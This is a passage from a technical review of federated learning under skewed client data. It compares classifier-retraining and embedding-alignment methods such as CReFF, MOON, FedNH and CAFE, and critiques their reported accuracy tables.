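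Retraining the classifier can also change which method looks best. MOON, which pulls clients' embeddings towards those of the global model, scored 49.9% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, below FedAvg's 52.3%. After Luo and colleagues retrained both classifiers on all the data, MOON was slightly ahead, 58.1% to 57.5%. That lead is within the variation between runs, but MOON's encoder was not as far behind FedAvg's as the original accuracies suggested.

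### CReFF: when some classes are rare everywhere

Global class imbalance is another source of classifier bias. Shang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning on Heterogeneous and Long-Tailed Data via Classifier Re-Training*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 0.01 and α = 0.5. They retrained one part of the network at a time on a balanced set of 100 images per class. Retraining the classifier gave the largest gain, about 15 points.

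They take this to mean that skew had affected the other parts less. However, 1,000 images are enough to improve a small linear layer and may be too few to repair a convolutional block, so part of the classifier's advantage may be that it is easier to retrain.

Their method, CReFF, has the server learn synthetic embeddings during federated training. In each round, the server broadcasts a retrained classifier alongside the ordinary global model. Each client runs its images through the global encoder and, for every class it holds, sends the average gradient of the loss with respect to the retrained classifier. The server averages these gradients over clients to get g_c. It then adjusts a set of synthetic embeddings for class c, 100 by default, until their gradient g′_c points the same way, by minimising

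(1/C) Σ_j [1 − cos(g_c[j], g′_c[j])]

where g_c[j] is the part of the gradient that belongs to classifier vector φ_j. Finally, it trains a new classifier on equal numbers of synthetic embeddings from every class.

The synthetic embeddings don't have to resemble real ones. In the gradient formula given earlier, each g_c[j] is only a weighted average of the class's embeddings, and many different sets of vectors can produce the same averages. Shang and colleagues found that the gradients soon matched almost perfectly while the embeddings remained quite different, which they see as a privacy benefit. Clients don't send class counts either, although the server can infer from the gradients which classes a client has.

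The table shows accuracy in per cent. α is 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.1 on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed dataset with 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | FedAvg | CCVR | CReFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 56.2 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 45.9 | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 30.3 | 33.4 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet-LT | 0.004 | 23.9 | 25.5 | 26.3 |

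CReFF's gain on CIFAR-10 grows from about 3 points to 14 as the imbalance gets worse, so a biased classifier explains a large part of the loss on long-tailed data. The gains are much smaller with 100 or 1,000 classes. On the ImageNet-LT classes with fewer than 20 training images, CReFF raised accuracy from 7.1% to 10.3%, which is still very low. CReFF leaves the encoder as FedAvg would have trained it, because clients train locally from the ordinary global model and use the retrained classifier only to compute gradients.

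### The 2026 probing study

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, makes the strongest case that the information survives. In its experiments, ten clients trained for 100 rounds, each making five passes over its local data per round with the Adam optimiser. Most of the networks were sparse, meaning that clients kept many weights at zero, which makes it easier to isolate the parts responsible for each class. A dense network served as a control.

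The paper tested each global model in two ways, both with the encoder frozen. The first trained a new linear classifier (a linear probe) for 50 passes. The second trained the existing classifier for five passes on just 200 balanced images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Split | Global model | Linear probe | Classifier retrained on 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
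| CIFAR-10, sparse CNN | IID | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse CNN | α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse CNN | α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse CNN | α = 0.05 | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, dense CNN | IID | 74.2 | 74.2 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dense CNN | α = 0.05 | 49.9 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse ResNet | IID | 59.7 | 54.0 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse ResNet | α = 0.05 | 34.2 | 49.4 | 42.9 |
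| Fashion-MNIST, sparse CNN | IID | 90.9 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse CNN | α = 0.05 | 76.7 | 89.8 | 86.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse ResNet | IID | 89.7 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparse ResNet | α = 0.05 | 72.4 | 83.4 | 82.2 |

When the data went from IID to α = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the sparse CNN's global model lost 25.2 points, but its probe lost only 3.8. The other networks show the same pattern, though the dense CNN's probe lost 8.4 points. The embeddings may hold more information than the probe results show. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the ResNet's original classifier scored 5.7 points higher than the probe. Both are linear classifiers on the same embeddings, so the probe had evidently not found the best solution.

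These results are hard to reconcile with those of Luo and colleagues, where a new classifier removed hardly any of the extra damage from heavy skew. One likely reason is that the two networks end their encoders at different points. Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has four more trained layers between the convolutional layers and the classifier, while the workshop paper's CNN sends its 4,096 convolutional outputs straight to the classifier. If the later layers lose information that the convolutional layers still hold, a probe placed after them will do badly even though a probe placed before them does well.

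Yu, Wei and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *TCT*. They divided a ResNet-18 into seven parts, trained it with FedAvg on a heavily skewed split of CIFAR-10, then froze the early parts and retrained the last few on the pooled data. They did the same with a network whose frozen parts had random weights. FedAvg alone reached 56.9% accuracy, and central training reached 91.9%.

| Parts retrained | Rest trained by FedAvg | Rest untrained |
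|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 77.9 | 35.4 |
| Last two | 87.0 | 67.3 |
| Last three | 89.3 | 80.2 |
| Last four | 90.6 | 88.0 |

A new classifier closed 21 points of the 35-point gap between FedAvg and central training. Retraining one more part of the network closed another nine, so the earlier layers still held information that the final embeddings had either lost or no longer encoded in a form a linear classifier could use.

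TCT, which Yu and colleagues built on this, uses all the layers. After FedAvg training, it represents each input by the gradient of one network output with respect to the network's parameters, keeping 100,000 randomly chosen coordinates. The clients then fit a linear model to these gradients with SCAFFOLD, which handles skewed client data well when the loss is convex. TCT raised accuracy by up to 37 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100, without balanced data on the server.

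### What an untrained encoder would score

A linear probe can do well even on an untrained encoder, because random convolutional filters preserve a lot of information about an image and a linear classifier can use some of it.

The accuracy obtained with untrained features depends heavily on the network. Yu and colleagues' untrained ResNet-18 gave 35.4% on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports 66.5% to 74.8% for very wide networks with untrained filters, above the 64.7% that the workshop paper's probe reached at α = 0.05. These wide networks had 1,024 or 2,048 filters per layer, compared with 64 to 256 in the workshop paper's CNN, and they also had trainable scales and offsets between layers. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) suggests that earlier high scores may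 have come from training more than just the final layer, and reports lower accuracy for random networks in which only that layer learns.

The workshop paper has no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from federated training. If an untrained copy of the CNN scored 60%, training would have added 8.5 points on IID data and 4.7 points at α = 0.05. Skew would then have removed nearly half of the gain from training, although the probe's accuracy fell by only 3.8 points. If the untrained copy scored 35%, skew would have removed only about a ninth of the gain. The ResNet results are probably more reliable, because its embedding has only 256 coordinates and its probe score of 49.4% is well above Yu and colleagues' 35.4%, though the two networks differ.

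### The remaining 15 points

After its classifier was retrained on 200 images, the sparse CNN at α = 0.05 was still 15 points below the IID model. The probe reached 64.7% on the same frozen embeddings, so about 11 of the 15 points come from how the classifier was retrained. The encoder has probably degraded too, as the workshop paper infers from the gap.

Two hundred images are very few for a classifier with 40,970 parameters. In the dense control, retraining on 200 images lowered the IID model's accuracy from 74.2% to 62.7%, only two points above the skewed model's 60.7%. In the sparse CNN, the IID model lost only 2.4 points, but it started from a classifier that already worked, while the skewed model started from a bad one, with only five short passes to correct it. A fairer test would start both classifiers from random weights.

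The difference between the two probes better estimates how much of the loss comes from the encoder. By that measure, the encoder accounts for 3.8 of the 25.2 points lost in the sparse CNN and 8.4 of the 24.3 lost in the dense one. This division is rough because it depends on where the encoder ends and leaves out what an untrained encoder would score.

It is also unclear what is wrong with the classifier. "Misaligned" suggests that the embeddings have rotated away from the classifier vectors, but the classifier could instead favour some classes too much. At α = 0.05, the ResNet recognised 79.4% of birds, 76.1% of trucks and no cats. Retraining only the ten bias terms would help distinguish the two explanations. If that restored most of the accuracy, rotation would be a poor description of the problem.

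### Circuits for single classes

Studies of circuits, small sets of convolutional channels that are each enough for the network to recognise one class, also support the argument that information survives. To find a circuit, researchers freeze the network's weights and learn which channels to switch off, minimising the loss on the class plus a penalty for every channel left on.

Haseeb, Masood and Sohail (2025), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Circuit Preservation in Federated Learning*, applied this to handwritten digits with five clients. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of channels they share divided by the number that appear in either. With IID data, different clients' circuits for the same digit had an overlap close to 1. With one digit per client, overlap fell below 0.3, but each client's circuit still recognised that client's digit almost perfectly when applied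 to the global model. With three digits per client, this accuracy swung between 0% and nearly 100% from round to round, though in a variant where all clients shared a digit, that digit's circuit stayed reliable. They concluded that conflicting updates make circuits collapse.

The 2026 workshop paper instead emphasises the circuits that survive. In its dense control, a client's circuits overlapped by about 0.90 from one round to the next, with or without skew. Between clients, the overlap was about 0.70 on IID data and 0.38 at α = 0.05. The global models still contained circuits that scored 97.5% to 100% on CIFAR-10 classes, including classes the whole model never recognised. For example, a circuit of 88 channels in the ResNet recognised 97.5% of cats.

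However, these scores count only images of the target class, so a circuit that labels every image "cat" would score 100% on cats. If the embedding has no negative coordinates, keeping only the channels that the classifier weights more heavily for cats than for any other class is enough to get nearly every image classified as a cat. The search for circuits doesn't penalise this, because it also uses only images of the target class. Running each circuit on images of the other nine classes would show whether it can tell its target class from the rest.

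The paper also reports that switching the circuits off reduced accuracy to almost zero for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because removing the channels that favour a class should stop the model from predicting it. The test can't show anything for a class whose accuracy was already 0%.

Low overlap between clients is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models doing a simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits. An overlap of 0.38 may therefore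 mean that clients compute different things, or that the search picked different channels from several that would work. Overlap was 0.70 on IID data, however, and the drop suggests that skew has some effect.

### Translating embeddings between models

The workshop paper fitted a linear map from the skewed CNN's embeddings to the IID CNN's to check whether the skewed model had kept the same features. The IID model's classifier scored 12.7% on the skewed embeddings before mapping and 66.3% after. The paper concludes that the features survive in a shifted coordinate system.

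This result adds less than it seems to. Two networks trained separately usually arrange their embeddings differently, so the score before mapping would probably be low even without skew. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is also a linear classifier on the skewed embeddings, so the 66.3% is close to a second probe result, obtained using the IID model.

A learned dictionary of 2,048 features translated embeddings in both directions between the IID and skewed models, and 98.7% of its features were active in both. The IID classifier scored 59.0% on embeddings translated from the skewed model, not far below the 64.2% it scored on its own embeddings after they had passed through the dictionary. The skewed model's classifier scored only 36.5% on embeddings translated from the IID model. Its low score even on these better embeddings is fairly good evidence that the classifier itself is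 faulty.

### How this fits with dimensional collapse

Shi and colleagues' finding that skew leaves embeddings varying in fewer directions is compatible with probes losing only a few points. Nine directions are enough to separate ten classes, so the workshop paper's CNN could lose most of its 4,096 dimensions without making the classes harder to separate.

A linear classifier can work with even fewer dimensions. Ten class means spaced evenly around a circle are separable in two dimensions, because each mean has the largest inner product with a classifier vector pointing in its own direction. However, this arrangement tolerates less noise. With means of length 1, an embedding at its class mean on the circle can move 0.31 before it reaches the boundary with a neighbouring class, compared with 0.75 in a simplex ETF. With 100 classes, the distances are 0.03 and 0.71. A loss of dimensions that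 is tolerable with ten classes could therefore ruin classification with 100.

The workshop paper tested only ten-class datasets, while Shi and colleagues' main measurements used CIFAR-100. A random encoder is also much less useful when there are many classes. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier on 4,096 random features reached 10.3% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The small gains from retraining classifiers on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-LT are consistent with the encoder limiting accuracy more than the classifier does on those datasets, but they don't show that lost dimensions are the reason.

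## Methods that hold client embeddings to a shared reference

Retraining the classifier can't bring back class information that the embeddings have lost. Several methods therefore act on the embeddings during local training, most of them by giving every client the same reference. The reference may be the broadcast model, one prototype per class, or a classifier that no client can change. A reference that the server computes from clients with skewed data can itself drift, and may pass their bias on to the next round.

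### MOON: the broadcast model as reference

Li, He and Song (2021), in *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, proposed MOON, which compares three embeddings of every training image. The embedding h comes from the model the client is currently training, h_glob from the broadcast model, and h_prev from the model the same client had at the end of its previous local training. The client minimises cross-entropy plus λℓ_con, where

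ℓ_con = −log [exp(sim(h, h_glob)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h_glob)/τ) + exp(sim(h, h_prev)/τ))]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The term with h_glob rewards agreement with the broadcast model, and the term with h_prev penalises similarity to the client's old model. The constant τ, 0.5 by default, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and λ sets the weight of this loss relative to cross-entropy. The reasoning is that the averaged model has learned from all clients, so its embeddings should be better than those of a model trained on one client's skewed data.

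The contrastive loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities:

ℓ_con = log(1 + exp(−(sim(h, h_glob) − sim(h, h_prev))/τ))

If h_glob and h_prev are equal, the loss is log 2 for any h, and MOON behaves like FedAvg. Otherwise, the loss is not lowest at h_glob. Suppose h_glob and h_prev are 60 degrees apart. At h = h_glob, the similarities of h to h_glob and h_prev are 1 and 0.5. If h turns a further 60 degrees away from h_prev, they become 0.5 and −0.5, so the difference between them grows from 0.5 to 1 and the loss falls. The contrastive term alone would therefore push the embedding past h_glob. One interpretation is that MOON keeps moving the client's embedding in the direction averaging moved it, from h_prev to h_glob.

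Li and colleagues compared MOON to a plain penalty on the distance between h and h_glob, in tests with ten clients and α = 0.5. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | FedAvg | Distance penalty | MOON |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 23.0 | 24.0 | 25.1 |

On CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, 20 of them active in each round, MOON with a larger λ reached 61.8% accuracy after 500 rounds, while FedAvg reached 55.0%. The gains depend partly on two layers that the paper adds to the end of every method's encoder. Without them, MOON's lead with ten clients shrank to 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100.

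MOON's main drawback is extra computation. Each batch goes forward through three models instead of one, though only the current model needs a backward pass. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, a MOON step takes 5/3 as long as a FedAvg step. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment*, found that MOON took 1.68 to 1.73 times as long to train as FedAvg, which fits this estimate. Clients upload nothing extra, but each has to store its old model, which may be many rounds out of date if the client rarely takes part.

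### When the broadcast model is already skewed

MOON's reference stays fixed during a round, but the server replaces it with a new average after each round, so it can drift across rounds. The loss treats any departure from the broadcast embeddings as drift, even when the client has improved on them. For example, the broadcast encoder may give cats and dogs similar embeddings, while a client with many images of both had learned to separate them. The contrastive term then pushes the client's new embeddings of these images away from its previous, better separated ones.

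The contrastive term doesn't correct the classifier directly either. Chen and Vikalo point out that it doesn't change the cross-entropy gradient for the classifier's bias terms. It doesn't change the gradient for the classifier vectors either, because it compares only embeddings, so a client still pushes away the vectors of classes missing from its data.

The results give some support to the worry about skewed references. On CIFAR-100, MOON's lead over FedAvg fell from 3.0 points at α = 0.5 to 1.5 at α = 0.1. Baek and colleagues tested MOON with 100 clients, ten of them active per round. It beat FedAvg on five of six datasets at α = 0.3 but did worse than FedAvg on five of six at α = 0.1. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, it fell from slightly above FedAvg to five points below. Stale client models could also explain the decline in these tests, because h_prev was typically about ten rounds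 old.

### Feedback alignment: the broadcast weights in the backward pass

The method of Baek and colleagues, FLFA, also refers to the broadcast model but adds no loss term. In ordinary backpropagation, a client sends the error signal back through each layer using that layer's current weights. These differ between clients once local training has begun. FLFA changes the backward pass in one layer per round:

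1. The server measures, layer by layer, how well the clients' updates agree with their mean. It picks the layer with either the lowest or the highest agreement, depending on a setting.
2. Clients use their own weights in that layer for the forward pass, as usual.
3. In the backward pass, they use the layer's broadcast weights instead.
4. After every step, they rescale these weights to the length of their own current ones.

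The effect is clearest when the chosen layer is the classifier. As shown earlier, the gradient for an embedding normally depends on the vectors φ_c^(0) + u_c, where u_c is what the client has added to the broadcast vector φ_c^(0) in this round. FLFA replaces each of these vectors in the gradient with a multiple of φ_c^(0). The client's updates still affect the predicted probabilities, but they no longer change the directions in which the classifier pulls the embeddings.

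The drawback is that clients no longer follow the exact gradient of their loss. Baek and colleagues prove convergence only to a region around a stationary point, and the region grows with the mismatch between the exact gradient and the one clients follow. A skewed broadcast model can also do harm. If its vectors for two classes are identical, the error signal at the classifier can't pull those classes apart at any point in the round. With ordinary backpropagation, the client's first classifier update would begin to separate them.

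At α = 0.3, FLFA raised FedAvg's accuracy by 0.2 to 3.2 points on six datasets and increased training time by at most 2%. On CIFAR-10, it also raised the ratio of the distance between class means to the spread within classes by about 20%. Replacing the broadcast weights in the backward pass with fixed random weights lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 64.0%. FLFA did not help every method. At α = 0.1 on PathMNIST, it raised FedAvg from 48.1% to 54.0% but lowered FedRS from 68.5% to 65.6% and server momentum from 59.0% to 55.3%.

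### FedProto: one shared prototype per class

Prototypes give clients one target per class instead of one per image. In FedProto, a client sends the server only its prototypes, which are the mean embeddings of the classes it holds. The server averages them class by class and sends the results back, and clients train with a penalty on the distance to these shared prototypes. Because the server doesn't average models, clients can use different network architectures.

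Each class gets one prototype, so a rare class has the same place in the reference as a common one, even if it contributes few gradients. The noise in that prototype depends on how the clients' means are weighted. Suppose two clients with the same encoder hold 1 and 99 examples of a class. Weighting their means by example count gives a pooled mean whose noise variance is 1/100 of the variance between examples. Weighting the clients equally gives about 25/100, because the single example counts for half. But with count weighting, the prototype mostly reflects the larger client's data. If the clients' encoders have already merged a rare class with a common one, the two prototypes will be close together under either weighting. The shared prototypes can therefore drift along with the encoders that produce them.

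Prototypes also reveal which classes a client has, and weighting them by class size requires the client to share those sizes too. As with CCVR, if a client has only one example of a class, the class mean is that example's embedding. In FedProto, the server at least doesn't have the encoder that produced the embedding. If clients upload both their encoders and their prototypes, someone with access to the server could search for an image that gives the same embedding.

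Dai, Chen and colleagues, in *Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Class Prototypes*, tested FedProto with 100 clients, ten active per round. They scored each client's own model on the classes in its training data, giving every class equal weight. At least in this setting, sharing prototypes gave much lower accuracy than sharing models. At α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, FedProto clients averaged 41.5%, slightly below the 42.8% of clients that trained alone, while FedAvg clients averaged 63.1%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 10.6%, 13.6% and 31.9%, respectively.

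### FedNH: prototypes that start evenly spread

Dai and colleagues combine prototypes with model averaging in their own method, FedNH. The prototypes also serve as the classifier vectors φ_c. Before training, the server chooses vectors of length 1 that make the smallest distance between any two as large as possible. If the embedding space has enough dimensions, this gives a simplex ETF. Each round then has four steps:

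1. The server broadcasts the encoder and the prototypes.
2. Clients train the encoder while keeping the prototypes fixed. They rescale every embedding to length 1 and use sφ_c · h as the score for class c, with a constant s such as 30.
3. Each client computes the mean embedding μ_kc of every class it holds, and sends a zero vector for every class it lacks.
4. The server averages the encoders and updates each prototype by φ_c ← ρφ_c + (1 − ρ)Σ_k v_k μ_kc, where v_k is client k's weight, then rescales it to length 1.

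The constant s is necessary because vectors of length 1 have inner products between −1 and 1. With ten evenly spread prototypes and s = 1, even a perfect embedding would get a probability of only 25% for its own class.

The zero vectors limit how far the prototypes of rare classes move. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and the server weights ten active clients equally. If all ten hold a class, their mean embeddings enter the update with a total weight of 0.1. If only one holds it, the weight is 0.01, so the prototype hardly moves. If none does, rescaling restores the old prototype exactly. But under FedAvg, clients without a class keep pushing its classifier vector away.

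FedNH lets its reference drift slowly so that the prototypes of related classes, such as wolf and dog, can move closer together. On CIFAR-100, prototypes of classes from the same broader category did become more similar. But too much movement reduces accuracy. Of five values of ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, the lowest, which allows the most movement, gave the worst accuracy on all three datasets.

### FedBABU and classifiers fixed as a simplex ETF

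A stricter option is to freeze the classifier throughout training. FedBABU (2021) starts with random classifier vectors and trains only the encoder. Clients can fine-tune the global model for their own use after training. FedETF (2023) fixes the classifier as a simplex ETF.

Freezing the classifier makes u_c zero at every step in the embedding gradient and keeps φ_c^(0) the same in every round. Two clients whose models give an image the same embedding will therefore pull it in the same direction, whatever labels they hold. Freezing also prevents the classifier vectors of rare classes from merging. The target can't drift because client data never changes it.

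The embeddings can still drift. A client with nine images of A and one of B mostly trains its encoder to move images towards φ_A, and this can move images of B towards φ_A too. Both clients have the same target for B, but one has far less data for learning to map images of B to it.

Fixing the target also reduces flexibility, because the encoder has to rearrange its embeddings to match preset vectors even when a small change to the classifier would have been enough. An ETF places all classes equally far apart, so it can't put related classes closer together. The designer also has to know the number of classes in advance, because adding one changes the angles between all the class vectors.

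Dai and colleagues compared global models from FedBABU and FedNH. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedBABU | FedNH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 66.4 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 35.1 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 36.1 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 37.7 | 30.3 | 38.7 |

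FedBABU trails FedAvg in every row, so freezing the classifier alone isn't enough. Uneven spacing between the class vectors is probably not the main reason, because random vectors in 512 dimensions usually have cosines within 0.1 of zero, compared with −0.11 in a ten-class simplex ETF. FedNH also rescales its embeddings, multiplies its scores by s and lets its prototypes move, so the table can't show which of these made the difference. On CIFAR-10, FedNH did worse than FedROD, which adds a second classifier with a class-balanced loss and reached 72.3% at α = 0.3.

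### A fixed ETF for images with several labels

*Neural Collapse-Inspired Multi-Label Federated Learning under Label-Distribution Skew* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to images that can have several labels, such as X-rays showing more than one disease. Models for such images usually give each class a separate yes-or-no probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z_c)).

A simplex ETF suits multi-label classification poorly if every class uses the same image embedding h. The ETF's class vectors φ_c sum to zero, so the scores φ_c · h also sum to zero and can't all be negative. Without bias terms, at least one class therefore always gets a probability of 50% or more, and a healthy patient's X-ray would always appear to show some disease. Similarly, an image with every label would always have at least one class at 50% or less.

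FedNCA-ML, the method of Peng and colleagues, gives each class its own embedding. An attention module uses φ_c, the ETF vector of class c, to pick out relevant parts of the image and combines them into that class's embedding, h_c. The score for the class is φ_c · h_c, so the scores no longer have to sum to zero. One extra loss pulls the embeddings of present classes towards their own ETF vectors. Another penalises the embedding of an absent class if it resembles some other class's vector.

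Peng and colleagues added these parts one at a time on composite images of skin lesions, with ten clients, α = 0.1 and at most five of the seven classes on each client. The F1 score averaged over classes was 40.7% with an ordinary classifier and 33.4% with the ETF alone. Adding the attention module raised it to 48.0%, and adding the two losses raised it to 51.4%. Peng and colleagues attribute the initial drop to embeddings that mix evidence for several labels.

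In another test, the attention module used learnable, randomly initialised class vectors, and the F1 score was 47.9, practically the same as with fixed ETF vectors. Fixed vectors did raise the area under the ROC curve, from 82.9% to 84.4%. The class-specific embeddings therefore seem to matter more than the fixed ETF geometry, at least for F1.

SphereFed, another method with a fixed classifier, gave mixed results in the same paper. On composite CIFAR-10 images at α = 0.5, its F1 score was 42.6, compared with 39.5 for FedAvg. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, its score was 33.5 at α = 0.05, compared with 57.6 for FedAvg. The PASCAL VOC networks started from pretrained weights, and forcing them to fit a new arrangement of classes may have undone some of that pretraining.

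### FedQuad: distances without a shared reference

Göksu and Pugeault (2025), in *FedQuad*, give clients no shared target. Each client compares an image a (the anchor) with another image p of the same class and with images n_1 and n_2 from two other classes. It adds the following loss to cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.5:

max(0, ‖h_a − h_p‖ − ‖h_a − h_n1‖ + m_1) + max(0, ‖h_a − h_p‖ − ‖h_a − h_n2‖ + m_2)

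The margins are m_1 = 1 and m_2 = 0.5. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to p than to each of the other images by at least the margin. (The paper's algorithm squares the distances, while its formula doesn't.)

A loss that depends only on distances between a client's own embeddings has no shared reference that could drift, but it can't align clients either. Rotating all of a client's embeddings leaves every distance unchanged, so two clients can both reach a loss of zero with incompatible embeddings. Any alignment has to come from the shared starting model and from averaging the clients' models. FedDecorr has the same limitation in principle, since it only penalizes correlations within a client.

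The client chooses the classes of n_1 and n_2 before it chooses the images, which gives rare classes more influence. If a client has 90 images of class A, nine of class B and one of class C, the single C image appears in the comparison for every A and B image. This may keep class C from merging with the others, but it also risks overfitting to one image. A client with fewer than three classes can't form the comparison.

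The table gives accuracy in per cent after 20 rounds.

| Dataset | Clients | Split | FedAvg | FedQuad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | IID | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | α = 0.5 | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | α = 0.3 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | α = 0.5 | 60.2 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | α = 0.3 | 44.3 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | α = 0.5 | 24.5 | 26.8 |

With ten clients, FedQuad's advantage grows with skew, as expected if the loss counteracts drift. With 200 clients, it performs worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-10. Göksu and Pugeault acknowledge that the method may weaken when clients have little data, because there are fewer informative comparisons. FedQuad also processes four images for every one that FedAvg processes, so a comparison at equal computing time would be fairer.

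### CAFE: subtracting the estimated drift

CAFE, the method of Fang and colleagues, tries to remove drift from the embeddings instead of giving them a target. It uses their split from earlier, in which an embedding has an invariant part and two drift parts. Their causal argument treats the server's and the client's optimisers as confounders, which influence both the embedding and the prediction and so create a misleading link between them. During local training, a client does the following for each batch:

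1. It computes the embeddings h with its current encoder.
2. It estimates two drift directions of length 1. The server's direction, d_G, comes from the broadcast classifier, and the client's direction, d_k, from the momentum updates it has made so far in the round.
3. It subtracts part of the embedding along each direction and divides the result by the length of h.
4. It divides each classifier vector by its own length plus a constant γ, so that long vectors lose most of their advantage.
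5. It multiplies the two to get the class scores, averages these over the batches so far in the round, and uses the average in the cross-entropy loss.

Leaving out the average over batches, the score for class c is

z_c = τ φ_c · [h − a(h · d_G)d_G − b(h · d_k)d_k] / ((‖φ_c‖ + γ)‖h‖)

where a and b control how much to subtract. The server aggregates the clients' updates with momentum. When the finished model classifies new images, it subtracts only the server's direction, because no client optimiser is involved any more. CAFE needs no class counts, but its estimate of drift comes from parameters that may themselves have drifted.

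The method assumes that the useful part of an embedding is orthogonal to both drift directions. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on long-tailed classification to support this assumption but don't test it. The earlier objection to the split also applies here. The server's direction is parallel to a classifier vector, so subtracting it can remove useful class information.

The subtraction has another problem when the drift directions aren't orthogonal. Take d_G = (1, 0), d_k = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 0), so that the embedding is entirely drift. With a = b = 1, the method subtracts (1, 0) and then (0.36, 0.48), leaving (−0.36, −0.48) instead of zero, because it subtracts the shared component twice. Smaller values of a and b would reduce the error, and subtracting the projection onto the plane of both directions would avoid it.

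Fang and colleagues tested CAFE on long-tailed data but don't state the imbalance factor. They used 100 clients, sampled a tenth of them each round, and ran five local passes. Clients uploaded at unequal rates, with the communication setting at 0.1, the most uneven they tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | α | FedAvg | FedProx | FedProto | MOON | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
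| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 41.7 | 48.5 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 40.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 87.2 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.4 |

CAFE comes first in every row, but the margins on Fashion-MNIST are unreliable. The paper's second results table repeats the setting in the last row with the same scores, except that MOON and FedProto are both at 89.4%. This reduces CAFE's lead over FedProto from 0.46 points to 0.03. The CIFAR scores agree between the two tables.

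FedAvg also looks weak on CIFAR-10. FedProx beats it there by 7 to 11 points, although the two were nearly equal in the comparisons by Yuan and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues discussed earlier. The learning rate of 0.001 may have left FedAvg undertrained. MOON is a more informative baseline, and CAFE beats it by 3.4 to 4.3 points on CIFAR-10.

Correcting for unequal participation seems to explain little of CAFE's advantage over FedAvg. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, CAFE led by about 26 points both when uploads were most even and when they were most uneven. From the most even setting to the most uneven, CAFE lost 2.4 points and FedAvg lost 1.9, while the other embedding methods, MOON and FedProto, lost 4.4 and 6.4.

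In the ablation, leaving out the subtraction from the embeddings lowered accuracy the most. This shows that the subtraction helps, but not that it removes drift while preserving useful information. Subtracting random directions instead, or measuring CKA between clients before and after the subtraction, would test this more directly.

### Rankings in independent comparisons

MOON has the most independent tests, and its lead over FedAvg doesn't hold up consistently. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

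| Comparison | Dataset | Clients | Split | FedAvg | MOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (MOON's own paper) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | α = 0.5 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Baek and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | α = 0.3 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Baek and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | α = 0.1 | 50.9 | 47.5 |
| Göksu and Pugeault | CIFAR-10 | 10 | IID | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Göksu and Pugeault | CIFAR-10 | 10 | α = 0.5 | 77.3 | 61.4 |
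| Fang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 100 | α = 0.1 | 41.7 | 63.0 |

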